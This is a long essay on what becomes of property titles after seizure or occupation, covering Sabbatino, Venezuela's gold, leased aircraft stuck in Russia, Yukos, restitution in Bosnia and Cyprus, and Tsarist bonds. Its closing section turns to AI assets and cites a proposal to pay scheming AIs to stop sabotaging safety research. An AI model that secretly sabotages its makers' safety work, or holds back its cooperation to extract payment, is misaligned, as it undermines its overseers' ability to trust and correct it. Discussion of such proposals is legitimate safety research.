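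Two lower courts found that the expropriation broke international law and that CAV therefore still owned the sugar. The Supreme Court reversed them in 1964 in *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino*. Justice Harlan's opinion relied on the act of state doctrine, which the Court later summarised as the rule that one nation's courts will generally not judge what another nation does within its own territory. The United States recognised Cuba's government, and the sugar was in Cuba when it was taken, so Cuba's title was good in New York too. Harlan was concerned that rulings on individual expropriations might interfere with the US government's bargaining over compensation.

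*The Act of State Doctrine after Sabbatino*, a law review article written soon after the decision, warned that the ruling would make companies hesitate to invest in developing countries. Congress also disliked the result. According to *Sabbatino Doctrine Modified in Foreign Assistance Act of 1964*, it substantially changed the rule in 1964, and CAV's side eventually kept the money.

An owner is in a stronger position if it already holds property belonging to the state that seized its assets. An American bank had lent money to a Cuban state bank against collateral. After Cuba seized the American bank's branches there, the bank sold the collateral for at least $1.8 million more than the debt. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let the bank set the value of the branches against the surplus it owed Cuba.

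English courts have a similar doctrine, with an exception for flagrant breaches of international law. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it took ten Kuwait Airways planes and passed a decree transferring them to its own airline. In 2002 the House of Lords refused to give the decree any effect.

### Governments that other states do not recognise

The act of state doctrine normally protects only a government that the court's own country recognises. A state's decision to recognise a foreign government can therefore settle whether its courts recognise a private title.

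In 1919 the Soviet authorities seized a plywood factory belonging to the Luther company, and in 1920 they sold some of its stock to a London firm called Sagor. Luther sued in England and won, because Britain had not recognised the Soviet government. While the appeal was pending, in April 1921, the Foreign Office told the parties that Britain now recognised the Soviets as the de facto government. The Court of Appeal therefore ruled for Sagor, and Luther lost its title to plywood that was already in England.

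If courts ignored everything an unrecognised government did, people living under it could not prove that they were married or had bought their houses. The standard answer to this problem comes from *Texas v. White* (1869), in which the US Supreme Court considered whether two men, George White and John Chiles, owned certain United States bonds. Congress had given Texas 5,000 bonds of $1,000 each in 1851 to settle a boundary question. In the last months of the Civil War, the state's military board handed some of them to White and Chiles, who promised war supplies in return.

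The US Supreme Court divided the acts of an unlawful government into two groups. Acts necessary to peace and good order among citizens, such as those governing marriage, inheritance and transfers of property, are generally valid. Acts that support rebellion, or are meant to defeat citizens' just rights, are void. The sale of Texas's bonds to White and Chiles helped the rebellion, so the state could reclaim them.

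In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised other states not to recognise South Africa's administration of Namibia, which had continued after the United Nations ended South Africa's right to govern there. The court made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring these would hurt the inhabitants.

These rules fit occupied Ukraine awkwardly. If one neighbour in Mariupol sells a flat to another through the Russian register, a foreign judge who followed *Texas v. White* might accept the sale as an everyday transaction. Transferring an absent owner's flat to a newcomer from Russia looks much more like an act meant to defeat the owner's rights. Someone who buys a flat three sales later may not know whether the title traces back to an ordinary sale or to a transfer of that kind.

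### Venezuela's gold in London

Britain stopped formally recognising governments in 1980, and for some years English judges had to decide for themselves who represented a state. Somalia's last government before the collapse had bought a cargo of rice that never reached Mogadishu, and a self-declared interim government claimed the proceeds in England. In 1992 the High Court considered whether the interim government had come to power constitutionally, how much of Somalia it controlled, and what dealings Britain had with it. The court ruled that it did not qualify as Somalia's government and refused it the money.

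In January 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó declared himself interim president. The British government recognised him on 4 February, although Nicolás Maduro still controlled the country. Each man appointed a board to run Venezuela's central bank, which kept about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In May 2020 Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for the gold, then worth about $1.95 billion, and proposed that the United Nations spend the money on Covid relief.

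Nobody disputed that Venezuela's central bank owned the gold held at the Bank of England, but the courts had to decide whose instructions the Bank of England should follow. The High Court ruled for the board appointed by Juan Guaidó in July 2020. The Court of Appeal reversed this in October, reasoning that Britain might regard Guaidó as the rightful president and Nicolás Maduro as the president in fact. In December 2021 the Supreme Court held that courts must follow the government on who is a foreign head of state, so English judges could not treat Maduro as president once ministers had recognised Guaidó.

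The remaining argument for Maduro's board was that Venezuela's top court had declared Guaidó's appointments void. The High Court in London refused to recognise those rulings in July 2022, and the Court of Appeal agreed in June 2023. By then Guaidó's interim government no longer existed, because the opposition assembly had voted to dissolve it at the end of 2022. Guaidó's board had won the case but had not got any gold out of the Bank of England, and Britain still did not recognise Maduro.

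American forces captured Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. The gold was still in London. At that month's price of over $4,000 an ounce, it was worth more than $4 billion, twice its value when the lawsuit began. Rodríguez's access to it still depended on whether British ministers would treat her side as Venezuela's government.

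Control of Venezuela's territory, army and courts did not help Maduro here, because the Bank of England held the gold and all the officials who could release it answered to British law.

### The airliners that stayed in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying 515 leased aircraft worth about $10 billion. A few dozen went back to their owners and 407 stayed, according to figures from the newspaper Vedomosti in Estado de Minas' *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026).

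The owners had about the best paperwork available. Many of the planes were on the aircraft registers of Bermuda or Ireland, and Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty that protects lenders and lessors of aircraft. Under it, a lessor can record its interest in an international register and, if the airline defaults, end the lease and take the plane. The airline usually also signs a form at the start of the lease that lets the lessor ask the aviation authority to deregister the plane and allow its export.

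Western sanctions forced the lessors to end their leases, and Mr Justice Butcher (2025), in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, describes how they then raced to recover their planes. AerCap, the Irish company that is the world's largest lessor, waited for planes to leave Russian airspace, then asked the authorities where they landed to ground them. This rarely worked unless the airline helped. Staff at Azur Air told AerCap that they would pull out circuit plugs after landing in Egypt and report a technical fault, so that AerCap could have the plane arrested. Egypt, under pressure from Russia, kept the plane until after a meeting with AerCap that October. David Houlihan, of the lessor Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, flew to Moscow to talk to each of his airline customers. One of them later tipped him off about a flight to Mexico City, where the company took the plane back. AerCap recovered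 18 aircraft from three airlines with Turkish connections, all but one with the airline's cooperation.

On 5 March the Russian aviation agency advised airlines to stop flying leased planes abroad because foreign authorities might arrest them. On 10 March an export ban came into force. Bermuda suspended the planes' airworthiness certificates two days later, but a Russian law of 14 March let the agency issue its own. The new rules let airlines register leased planes in Russia without the lessor's consent or proof that the old register had removed them, although an international convention allows only one registration at a time. By 22 March Russia had moved almost 800 planes to its register. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told senators that the West would not service the planes or let them go, because "we took someone else's property".

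The Cape Town remedies failed at the final step, getting the plane out of Russia. A lessor could end its lease and get help from Bermuda, but it still needed the cooperation of Russia's customs service, border guards and National Guard to remove the plane. The export ban put customs in charge of stopping it from leaving, with support from the other two.

AerCap could not always enforce its title, even abroad. In June 2022 an Aeroflot plane landed in Sri Lanka, and AerCap obtained a court order for its arrest the same day. Russia threatened to end an arrangement to supply the country with oil and gas, and Aeroflot announced that it would stop flying there. Sri Lanka released the plane four days after the order.

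### Who paid for the planes

Russian airlines could fly the leased planes at home for years, but they could not safely send them to most other countries. In August 2022 the government offered the airlines 15-year loans at 1.5% to buy the planes, and by March 2023 it had set aside about 300 billion roubles.

AerCap made six settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer between August and December 2023, for $1.3 billion in total. One of them brought in $646 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines on lease to the Aeroflot group, according to Travel Extra's *AerCap settles €611m invasion insurance claim for aircraft leased to Aeroflot*. DAE received $119 million for planes leased to Aeroflot. The lessors gave up their title in some of the settlements. Butcher accepted that the Russian side would not have paid more, because it was in a very strong bargaining position. Western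 governments also had a say in such deals. The US Commerce and Treasury departments approved a later AerCap settlement, according to Aviation News Online's *AerCap receives EUR112 million insurance payout for aircraft stranded in Russia*.

The lessors also claimed on their own insurance, mostly from companies in London, which had agreed to pay if the airlines' policies did not. The trial covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for over $4.5 billion, according to the summary issued with the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). The insurers argued, among other things, that the planes were not lost, because the airlines had them undamaged and the lessors still had title and could sell it.

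Butcher held in June 2025 that an owner has lost a plane if it has probably been deprived of possession for good, even if it can still get money for the title. He dated the loss to 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect. Because a government order caused the loss, the insurers who covered war risks had to pay.

The insurers had charged very little for that risk. They calculated that a year of AerCap's war-risk cover for planes still out on lease would cost $1,868 for a limit of $100 million. A specialised policy against failing to repossess a plane would have cost about $900,000. The insurers took this difference as proof that the cheaper policy was never meant to cover a case like this, but AerCap won.

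AerCap's victory may not be final. In spring 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the war-risks insurers to appeal on all their grounds, according to *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026) by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that has represented AerCap in the case. One ground is that AerCap was not completely deprived of the planes because it could sell them to the Russian side at market value. When the firm reported this, the court had ordered a five-day hearing but not yet fixed the date.

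Two insurers, Chubb and Fidelis, tried to recover their payouts from the reinsurers behind the airlines' policies. They had paid AerCap $57.6 million and $240 million, according to Corry (2026), in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*. In May 2026 the court dismissed their claims, which Mondaq's *Double Trouble* puts at about $350 million in total. They have to use subrogation instead, which means pursuing the lessor's claim in its place. A separate trial of lessors' claims on the airlines' policies was due to begin in October 2026, and the reinsurers planned to argue that Russian law bars the lessors from claiming directly, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

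Russian courts have tried to stop some of these cases. English judges ruled in 2024 that lessors were very unlikely to get a fair trial in Russia. In October 2026 a Moscow court ordered three foreign companies to drop an English claim for $62 million over two Boeing 737s leased to the airline Alrosa, as ПРАЙМ's *Иск к "Согазу" на 62 миллиона запретили рассматривать в Англии* (2026) reports. Sogaz, the insurer they were suing, had asked for the order. Such an order can hurt a company with assets in Russia that officials could seize, but a company with none there can probably ignore it.

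By February 2026 AerCap had recovered $3.0 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss* (2026). That is more than the $2.7 billion charge it took in 2022, reported in Law Society Gazette's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case*, and about 86% of the $3.5 billion that AirInsight reported it had claimed from insurers. Neither comparison includes lost rent of $33 million a month, which would have come to about $1.6 billion over four years if all the leases had continued. More than 40% of the $3.0 billion came from the 2023 settlements with the Russian side, and much of the rest came from London insurers.

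Other lessors have done worse. By the end of 2025, Russian companies had reached settlements on 204 aircraft, about half of those that stayed in Russia. Just over 200 are still in dispute, and the Russian government plans to extend its special rules for them to the end of 2028. The Currency's *From Russia with love* reports that AerCap received $28 million for two more planes in the first half of 2026, so some Russian airlines were still paying four years after the ban.

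### Yukos

Yukos was once Russia's largest oil company. After its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was arrested in 2003, the authorities presented it with enormous tax bills. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production company, Yuganskneftegaz, to pay them. Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Houston, and a judge there temporarily barred the expected buyer, the state gas company Gazprom, and its Western banks from taking part in the auction. The order led the banks to withdraw their money, but Russia found other funding. An unknown company won the auction with a bid of $9.35 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the winner within days.

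Yukos's main shareholders could not recover the oilfields, so they took the Russian state to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. In July 2014 the tribunal in The Hague put their damages at $66.7 billion. It deducted a quarter for Yukos's tax abuses, leaving about $50 billion, the largest award of its kind. A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016, and an appeal court restored it in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, by which time interest had raised the total to more than $65 billion.

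The former Yukos shareholders have collected almost nothing of their arbitration award against Russia. Courts in more than 170 countries should in principle enforce it, but the shareholders have to find property that belongs to the Russian state and that a court will let them take. Embassies, warships and central bank reserves are generally immune from seizure. Oil tankers belong to companies such as Rosneft, which are legally separate from the state. The oil itself comes from fields that a recognised government took within its own territory, so under the act of state doctrine a buyer can acquire good title to it. In 2015 the shareholders had Russian assets frozen in Belgium and France, and Russia threatened to retaliate. Belgium passed a law that year, and France the next, requiring a judge's permission before anyone seizes a foreign state's property.

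A much smaller Yukos claim succeeded. Yukos Capital, a company in the group, had lent money to Yuganskneftegaz before the auction. Arbitrators in Moscow ordered repayment in 2006, but Russian courts annulled the awards after Rosneft took over the borrower. In 2009 an Amsterdam appeal court enforced the awards anyway because it found that the Russian judges had not been independent. Rosneft, which had assets in Europe and wanted to keep doing business there, paid about $425 million in 2010. Unlike the Russian state, it could not claim immunity.

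### What each possessor needed

| Claim | Amount | Recovered | Time | What the possessor needed from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AerCap's aircraft in Russia | $3.5 billion in insurance claims | $3.0 billion | 4 years from the loss | Airports where nobody would arrest the planes |
| Venezuela's gold | $1.95 billion in 2020 | Nothing, for either board | More than 5 years from the lawsuit | For Maduro, the Bank's consent |
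| Yukos shareholders' award | $50 billion plus interest | Almost nothing | 11 years from the award | Buyers for the oil, who did not need the shareholders' consent |
| Yukos Capital's loans | About $425 million | About $425 million | 4 years from the awards | Access to business and assets in Europe |

The size of the claim also seems to have mattered. Rosneft could pay $425 million and carry on trading, while Russia had good reason to fight a $50 billion bill in every court. The aircraft claims also had an advantage over those for the gold and the oilfields, because insurers outside Russia had promised to cover the loss and a London court could make them pay without the help of any Russian official.

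Maduro lost access to the gold although he had the stronger hold on Venezuela. If the 31 tonnes had been in a vault in Caracas, British recognition would have given Guaidó at most a claim against anyone who bought the bars and brought them to England. Foreign courts could help most where the property, or someone who owed money for it, was already within their reach. Even outside Russia, the aircraft lessors needed governments willing to resist Russian pressure, and Sri Lanka gave in after four days.

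## How often old titles are restored, and what they sell for in the meantime

AerCap got most of its money because the Russian airlines wanted clean title to the planes and London insurers owed it cover. A family whose house lies behind an army's lines usually has no one like this to collect from. Its deed earns nothing now but may be worth something if the war ends or the government changes. The price a buyer would pay today depends on how likely that is in any given year and how heavily the buyer discounts future money.

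### Pricing a lost title and a doubtful one

Suppose an owner has lost a plot that would sell for 100 if nobody disputed who owned it. Each year she has a 2% chance of getting it back for good, and buyers want a return of 8% a year. If V is the price of her lost title, then in a year the title will be worth 100 with probability 2% and otherwise still V, because her yearly chance of restoration won't have changed. So V = (0.02 × 100 + 0.98V)/1.08, which gives V = 20. In general, with a yearly restoration rate h and a required return r, a lost title is worth h/(h + r) of the secure price.

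If the chance of restitution is 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years. Yet more than 60% of the title's price comes from the chance, about 18%, that the titleholder recovers the plot within the first ten years, and restitution in the distant future adds almost nothing.

The person now using the plot, by contrast, risks losing it. The plot earns him 8 a year, so at a discount rate r of 8% it is worth 100 if he is sure of keeping it. If he faces an annual hazard rate λ of losing it without compensation, it is worth r/(r + λ) of that price. If λ is also 8%, that is 50%.

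When the owner's return is the only threat to the occupant, her yearly chance of recovering the land (h) equals his yearly chance of losing it (λ). The prices of her title and his possession then add up to 100, since anyone who buys both has a secure plot. At 2% a year, her title is worth 20 and his possession 80. If banks refuse to lend on disputed land, the two together may cost less than 100, and someone who buys both can keep the difference.

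Both formulas assume that the yearly chance never changes, that the income doesn't grow, that buyers care only about the average result, and that the loss or the return is complete. They also leave out back rent and legal costs. If the owner spends 1 a year keeping her claim alive, her title is worth 10 instead of 20. Its value also falls from 20 to 10 if restitution pays only half the value.

### Bosnia

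The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, gave people who had fled the right to recover their homes. The municipal officials who had to evict the new occupants had often put them there. By January 2001, officials in the canton around Goražde had decided 2,152 of 2,399 claims, but only 434 owners, or 18%, had their homes back, according to *Review of Implementation of the Property Laws in Federation of BiH* (2001), a table from the Office of the High Representative, the international office that supervised the peace. Most claimants there had a ruling but no officer willing to carry it out. In the town of Bugojno, 58% had their homes back.

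The High Representative dismissed officials who obstructed the peace agreement. The OSCE, a European security organisation that helped to monitor the programme, blamed a backlog late in the programme on the previous heads of the municipal offices. Owners had repossessed 201,566 of the 216,686 homes claimed, or 93%, by the end of February 2004, according to the OSCE's *February figures show repossession of properties in Bosnia and Herzegovina remains unchanged* (2004).

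That figure may be slightly too high. A month earlier, the Office of the High Representative's *Joint report suggests property law implementation in BiH nears completion* (2004) had given almost the same number for claims that local authorities had "finalized", and put the share of positive decisions at almost 93%. If the finalised claims included refusals, the share of claimed homes that went back to their owners could be as low as 86%. Either share is remarkably high for a country whose officials had resisted restitution for years.

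Not all owners who got their homes back lived in them, and many sold. According to the High Representative's 2004 report to the United Nations, about 1 million of the more than 2 million people displaced by the war had returned to their former homes.

Bosnia also shows that the formula overvalues a lost title when most recoveries come late. Owners recovered 93% of homes in a little over eight years, which is about 28% a year. At that rate, a lost title would have been worth 78% of a secure one at the end of the war. But owners recovered few homes in the early years. If every owner had waited exactly seven years, the title would have been worth 58%. A buyer in 1996 could not have known that foreign officials would start sacking mayors, and would probably have paid much less than either figure.

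### East Germany and South Africa

East German titles had been dormant for up to forty years when the two German states agreed in 1990 that returning property would take priority over paying compensation. Former owners and their heirs filed more than two million claims to land and buildings. Offices decided nearly all of them within about a decade, returning the property in roughly a fifth of cases and rejecting close to half.

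The law ruled out returning many properties. East Germans who had acquired a house in good faith could keep it, and the earlier owner received compensation. Land that the Soviet occupiers had expropriated between 1945 and 1949 stayed with its new owners or the state, and the Constitutional Court upheld this in 1991. An investor who promised jobs or building work could also take priority over a claimant, who then received money instead. Parliament had introduced that exception because investors would not build on a site while its ownership was in doubt.

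Bosnian occupants had lived in their homes for a few years, and many had homes of their own to reclaim elsewhere. East German occupants had lived in theirs long enough to raise children. Cambodia, where records were destroyed even more thoroughly, refused to reopen old titles. The age of a claim seems to matter a good deal, though Bosnia also had foreign troops and an official who could overrule any mayor.

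South Africa lets people claim land that they lost under racial laws after 1913. They had lodged over 63,000 claims by the 1998 deadline, which became nearly 80,000 after officials split some of them, according to GroundUp's *28 years later, thousands of land claims are still outstanding* (2026). Thousands are still open. The government has set aside R2.5 billion to settle 307 claims in 2026/27, about R8 million each. According to SAnews' *Government's Restitution Programme makes progress*, it has spent about R27 billion on restoring 3.9 million hectares and paid claimants R27.6 billion in cash. Even with a willing government and working courts, the process has taken more than a quarter of a century so far, largely because buying land back from its present owners is expensive.

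### Cyprus: title after thirty-five years

In the summer of 1974 Turkey invaded northern Cyprus after a coup that aimed to unite the island with Greece. Between 162,000 and 170,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, according to the International Crisis Group's *Cyprus* (2010), a report on the property dispute by a conflict research organisation. Turkish Cypriots fled north. The northern administration, which declared itself a state in 1983 and is recognised only by Turkey, gave the empty Greek Cypriot houses to refugees, veterans and settlers from Turkey.

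In *Land for Peace*, the journalist Aygin (2015) describes a small house in Kyrenia that her parents received after leaving their own property in Limassol. When the crossing points opened in 2003, its Greek Cypriot owner came to visit. The five-year-old child of Aygin's brother was sleeping in the room where the owner's five-year-old daughter had slept in 1974. The owner had coffee, picked lemons from his tree and left.

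For almost ten years the northern authorities issued no deeds for such houses. In 1983 they began giving deeds to refugees who had left equivalent land in the south, and in 1995 they began giving them to the remaining occupants, including settlers. By March 2012 the northern registry had recorded some 200,000 transactions, and lenders had taken Greek Cypriot land as security for billions of dollars in loans.

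The European Court of Human Rights at first treated the old titles as fully valid. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), it held that the northern administration could not deprive Greek Cypriots of ownership, only of possession. An owner could therefore claim compensation for lost use, and keep claiming it for as long as Turkish troops stayed.

By 2010 the European Court of Human Rights had changed its view of what such a title gave its owner. In *Takis Demopoulos and Others v Turkey* (2010), eight groups of owners asked for access to their land, which some had inherited and might never have seen. The judges wrote that with time "the holding of a title may be emptied of any practical consequences". The owners had not formally lost their property, and the court rejected the idea that a military occupation could transfer title by the mere passage of time. But because the link between title and possession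 had weakened, Turkey did not have to return every house and could pay or offer other land instead.

The owners argued that this let Turkey profit from an illegal invasion. The court answered that property is a commodity that money can replace, and that it could not order the eviction of large numbers of men, women and children. It also thought that refusing to deal with any northern institution would leave people without protection, citing the Namibia opinion. It declared the cases inadmissible because the owners had not yet used the north's own property commission. It added that owners did not have to use the commission and could wait for a political settlement.

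The concern for the occupants is hard to dismiss, since many were refugees themselves, but the reliance on time is weaker. When English law extinguishes a title because someone else has long occupied the land, the owner has had years to sue and evict him. The Greek Cypriots had sued, and Turkish soldiers had kept them out for the whole period that now counted against their remedy. A possessor who learns that delay reduces what he eventually owes has a reason to delay. If the share of value recovered through restitution shrinks by 2% a year, a lost title that was worth 20 is worth about 16 after ten years.

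### The Immovable Property Commission

The commission opened in March 2006 under a northern law that the European Court had prompted. A claimant has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the land was registered in her name, or that of the person she inherited it from, on 20 July 1974. The commission can return the land, exchange it for other land or pay compensation.

Immediate return is possible only if the northern authorities have not passed the land to a private person and don't need it for the army or another public purpose. For other land, the commission can offer only an exchange or money if building, such as a hotel on a former lemon grove, has added more than the property's original value, or if an approved project would do so.

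When the European Court approved this system, the commission had ordered return with compensation in four of its 85 concluded cases, and the judges relied on this as evidence that return was a real possibility. The share has since fallen. According to the Court's *K.V. Mediterranean Tours Limited v. Türkiye* (2025), the commission had finalised 1,869 of 7,800 applications by October 2024. It had ordered the return of at least part of the property in 14 of them (about 0.7%), and in one more after a political settlement. Türkiye (2024) maintains, citing the 2010 ruling, that the scarcity of returns doesn't undermine the commission's effectiveness.

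| Programme | Claims | Decided | Property returned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 216,686 | over 99% | 86–93% of claims | about 8 years from the end of the war |
| East Germany | more than 2 million | nearly all | roughly a fifth of decided claims | about 10 years from reunification |
| Northern Cyprus, to October 2024 | 7,800 | 24% | 0.7% of decided claims | over 18 years from the commission's opening |

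The claim in the 2025 case shows how long the process can take. The company owned a building complex in Varosha, the resort district of Famagusta that the Turkish army fenced off in 1974, and applied to the commission in July 2010. The north's lawyers obtained repeated adjournments because the land registry had not written its report. Then an Islamic foundation claimed an older title, after a northern court had ruled in 2005 that land in the district belonged to an endowment of 1748. The north's highest administrative court let the foundation join the proceedings, though it later said in another case that such a claim could not defeat an owner with deeds from before July 1974. The authorities filed their defence in December 2019, more than nine years after the company applied. The company then stayed away from hearings for some years, but the European Court still found that the commission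 had failed to act with proper diligence. The claim was still open in 2025.

The commission's reported output has since risen sharply. By 14 August 2026 it had processed 3,592 of the 8,755 applications it had received, according to Politis' *More Greek Cypriots Turn to Property Commission* (2026), up from 2,144 the previous November. These counts should be read with caution, because Cyprus Mirror's *£106 Million Paid for 230 Property Applications by the IPC* (2025) had already given 2,171 concluded cases in June 2025, more than the November figure. The total awarded was also £662.9 million in both July and August 2026, although the commission had processed 304 more cases in between. Either those cases ended without an award or nobody had updated the total.

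Ayfer Said Erkmen, a former chairman of the commission, calculated that its awards averaged about £16,000 per donum (roughly 1,000 square metres), and that paying for all 1.4 million donums of Greek Cypriot land would cost £22.4 billion (Cyprus Mail, *Compensating all Greek Cypriots through IPC may cost €26bn*, 2024). By that estimate, the commission has awarded 3% of the total in twenty years. At its pace since October 2024, about £104 million a year, the rest would take another two centuries. A Turkish Cypriot columnist quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Over 7,200 applications lodged at IPC* (2023) had estimated that the process would take 3,000 years.

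Individual applicants can expect to do better than that, because most owners have not applied. Between August 2024 and June 2025 the commission concluded about 7% of its backlog a year. At that rate, and with r at 8%, the formula puts the value of a new claim at a little under half of the eventual award. The award can take account of any rise in the land's value up to the day of payment, which offsets part of the delay. According to Council of Europe figures for August 2024, owners can also be compensated for loss of use at 5% of the property's value a year.

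Owners who accept money give up the title for good. The Cypriot government discourages owners from applying, but applications rose after 2020, when the northern leadership began to open Varosha. Politis attributes the rise to financial need and says applicants know they will get less than the land is worth. The Cypriot government is now preparing payments for owners who keep their titles. The levy that would fund them raises about €20 million a year, or roughly €10 a month for each person who fled in 1974.

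In 2024 the main source of the commission's funding for buyouts was the sale of real estate to foreigners, according to Cyprus Mail's *New round of compensation coming from north's property commission* (2024). New buyers in the north are thus helping to pay off the old owners, which slowly reunites title and possession.

### Price gaps in northern Cyprus

Both sides accept the title to land that Turkish Cypriots already owned in 1974, so the gap between its price and that of formerly Greek Cypriot land should measure the risk of restitution. By the formula for a held asset, the premium on the safe land equals λ/r, where λ is the yearly chance of losing the riskier land and r is the discount rate. If safe land costs 25% more and r is 8%, buyers are acting as if they expect a 2% chance each year of losing formerly Greek Cypriot land.

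Reports of the price gap between disputed and undisputed titles in northern Cyprus are less precise. A Turkish Cypriot official told Crisis Group that the few plots of original Turkish Cypriot land "became very expensive" in the years after 1974. The estate agent Afik Group tells buyers that some compensation may be payable on land given to veterans and settlers if there is a political settlement, which is a reason to pay less for it. Undisputed titles are also scarce. Greek City Times reported that only 975 of 4,209 properties for sale in the north, or 23%, had Turkish Cypriot deeds.

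Location distorts any price comparison between disputed and undisputed land. Aygin notes that the most developed areas, including the Kyrenia coast, are mostly Greek Cypriot land. A disputed plot by the sea may cost more than an undisputed one inland, so average prices could show no discount for disputed title even if buyers worried a great deal about it.

MoneyWeek's *Northern Cyprus is attractive* put property prices in the north of the island at less than half those in the south and attributed the gap to insecure title. If that were the whole explanation, then at 8% interest buyers would have been expecting a risk of losing their property above 8% a year, enough to dispossess more than half of them within a decade. Nothing like that had happened since 1974. The north's isolation, with no recognised government and no direct flights from most countries, probably accounts for a large part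 of the gap.

The risk is also much lower for a Turkish Cypriot family with no assets abroad than for a foreign buyer who has them. When MoneyWeek wrote, a Greek Cypriot, Meletis Apostolides, was suing the Orams, a British couple who had built a villa on his land. Northern officials would never have carried out a southern court's order to demolish it. But the Orams had a home in England, and in January 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that Apostolides could enforce his Cypriot judgment there. The Cyprus Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Legal consequences (criminal and/or civil) for foreign citizens* warns other foreigners of the same danger.

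Political news can change these expectations quickly. In April 2004, 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against a United Nations plan that would have returned some of the land and paid compensation for the rest. Until then, according to Crisis Group, many Turkish Cypriots had built only modestly on Greek Cypriot plots. After the vote, developers decided that no settlement was coming and covered much of the northern coast in villas and hotels. In the formula, λ had fallen, so possession was worth more. The new construction then made return even less likely.

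### Syria and Ukraine

Syrian owners' chances of recovering their property changed in a fortnight, when rebels drove out Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The interim constitution of March 2025 provides for the return of property that Assad's terrorism court had confiscated, and for an end to the special security controls on property documents. Refugees who would have needed approval from the security services they had fled can now go and look at their houses. The chance of recovery has plainly risen for a family whose home is standing and whose entry is in the register. It has risen much less for people from informal districts who never had an entry, or whose streets Assad's government cleared for redevelopment. Syria also has no equivalent of Bosnia's High Representative, so a claimant has to rely on local officials to remove an occupant who may have armed allies.

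Ukrainian owners have been offered a claim to compensation while Russia still holds their homes. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage in The Hague, which began accepting claims in April 2024. The register records losses inside Ukraine's recognised borders since 24 February 2022, but does not value or pay them. In December 2025, 35 states and the European Union signed a convention to create a claims commission that would decide how much each person is owed. The commission can start only once the convention has 25 ratifications and there is enough money to operate it.

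Unlike the Russian register offices, this system does not require an owner from Mariupol to appear in person before the occupier's officials. The difficulty is finding someone to pay, since Russia has not accepted the process. European governments hold some €210 billion of Russia's frozen central bank reserves, but EU leaders decided in December 2025 to fund Ukraine by borrowing and left the reserves untouched.

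Claims from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait give an idea of how much can be recovered. A United Nations commission received about 2.7 million claims for $352 billion, awarded $52 billion, or 15%, and made its last payment in 2022, more than thirty years after the war. It succeeded because Iraq had lost and the Security Council could take a share of its oil revenue. Russia could veto a similar arrangement for Ukraine. If a Ukrainian claim has a 5% chance each year of being honoured and would then pay half the loss, it is worth about 19% of the loss today, discounted at 8% a year. If it would pay only 15%, as the Kuwait awards did overall, it is worth less than 6%.

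### Tsarist bonds

French savers had lent the Tsar's government about 12 billion gold francs before the Bolsheviks repudiated the debt in February 1918. The bonds kept trading in Paris, leaving an unusually long record of what people will pay for a claim the debtor has declared void. The economic historian Kim Oosterlinck studied this record in *Hope Springs Eternal* (2016) and found that prices did not collapse on the news. Investors kept paying substantial sums for bonds on which Russia no longer paid interest.

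The same formula gives the yearly chance of full restoration implied by such prices. If a repudiated bond sells for a fraction p of the price of a secure one, that chance is r × p/(1 − p), where r is the interest rate. At 6% interest, the implied chance is 6% a year for a bond at half the secure price, 1.5% at one-fifth, and about 0.3% at one-twentieth.

French holders waited until 1997, when Russia agreed to pay $400 million for the bonds and for confiscated French property together. The gold in 12 billion francs would have cost more than $35 billion by then, so they recovered about 1%, without interest. Even full repayment after 79 years would have been worth only 0.2% of the secure price to someone who discounted at 8%. Anyone who paid half price in 1918 lost almost all of their money, but the price may still have been reasonable, because the civil war could have gone the other way.

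The price also doesn't show whether buyers expected a small chance of full payment or a likely partial one. A bond at 40% of the secure price might reflect a 4% yearly chance of payment in full, with interest rates at 6%, or near-certainty of a quick settlement at forty centimes in the franc. When few bonds change hands, the quoted price reflects only the few holders who want to sell and the most hopeful buyers. A political settlement would also have paid every holder at once, so a cautious investor could not spread the risk by buying several Russian loans and would offer less than the average payout.

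Oosterlinck describes several hopes among buyers of the Russian bonds. Some counted on a White victory, or on the Bolsheviks resuming payment to obtain new credit. Others expected Poland and other new states to take over part of the debt. Many looked to the French government, which had been covering the interest during the war and might compensate its own voters. A high bond price in Paris could therefore mean that investors expected the French government to pay, even if they thought Moscow never would.

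## Which of an AI's assets would depend on human courts

People who bought Tsarist bonds in Paris held a claim that was worth nothing unless some government chose to pay. An AI system's bank balance would be a similar claim. The system could use some other assets without anyone's consent, such as the secret key to a store of cryptocurrency. Most of what it would need, including electricity and computer chips, falls between these two cases.

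### Who would hold the title

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own a building or sue a bank in its own name. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a workaround for misaligned AIs that secretly work against their makers but are still too weak to take over. Humans would pay such a system to stop sabotaging safety research, for example, or to report security flaws. The AI company would donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would help the AI choose harmless uses for it. Most of the money would probably stay invested until humans could check, perhaps years later, whether the AI had kept the deal.

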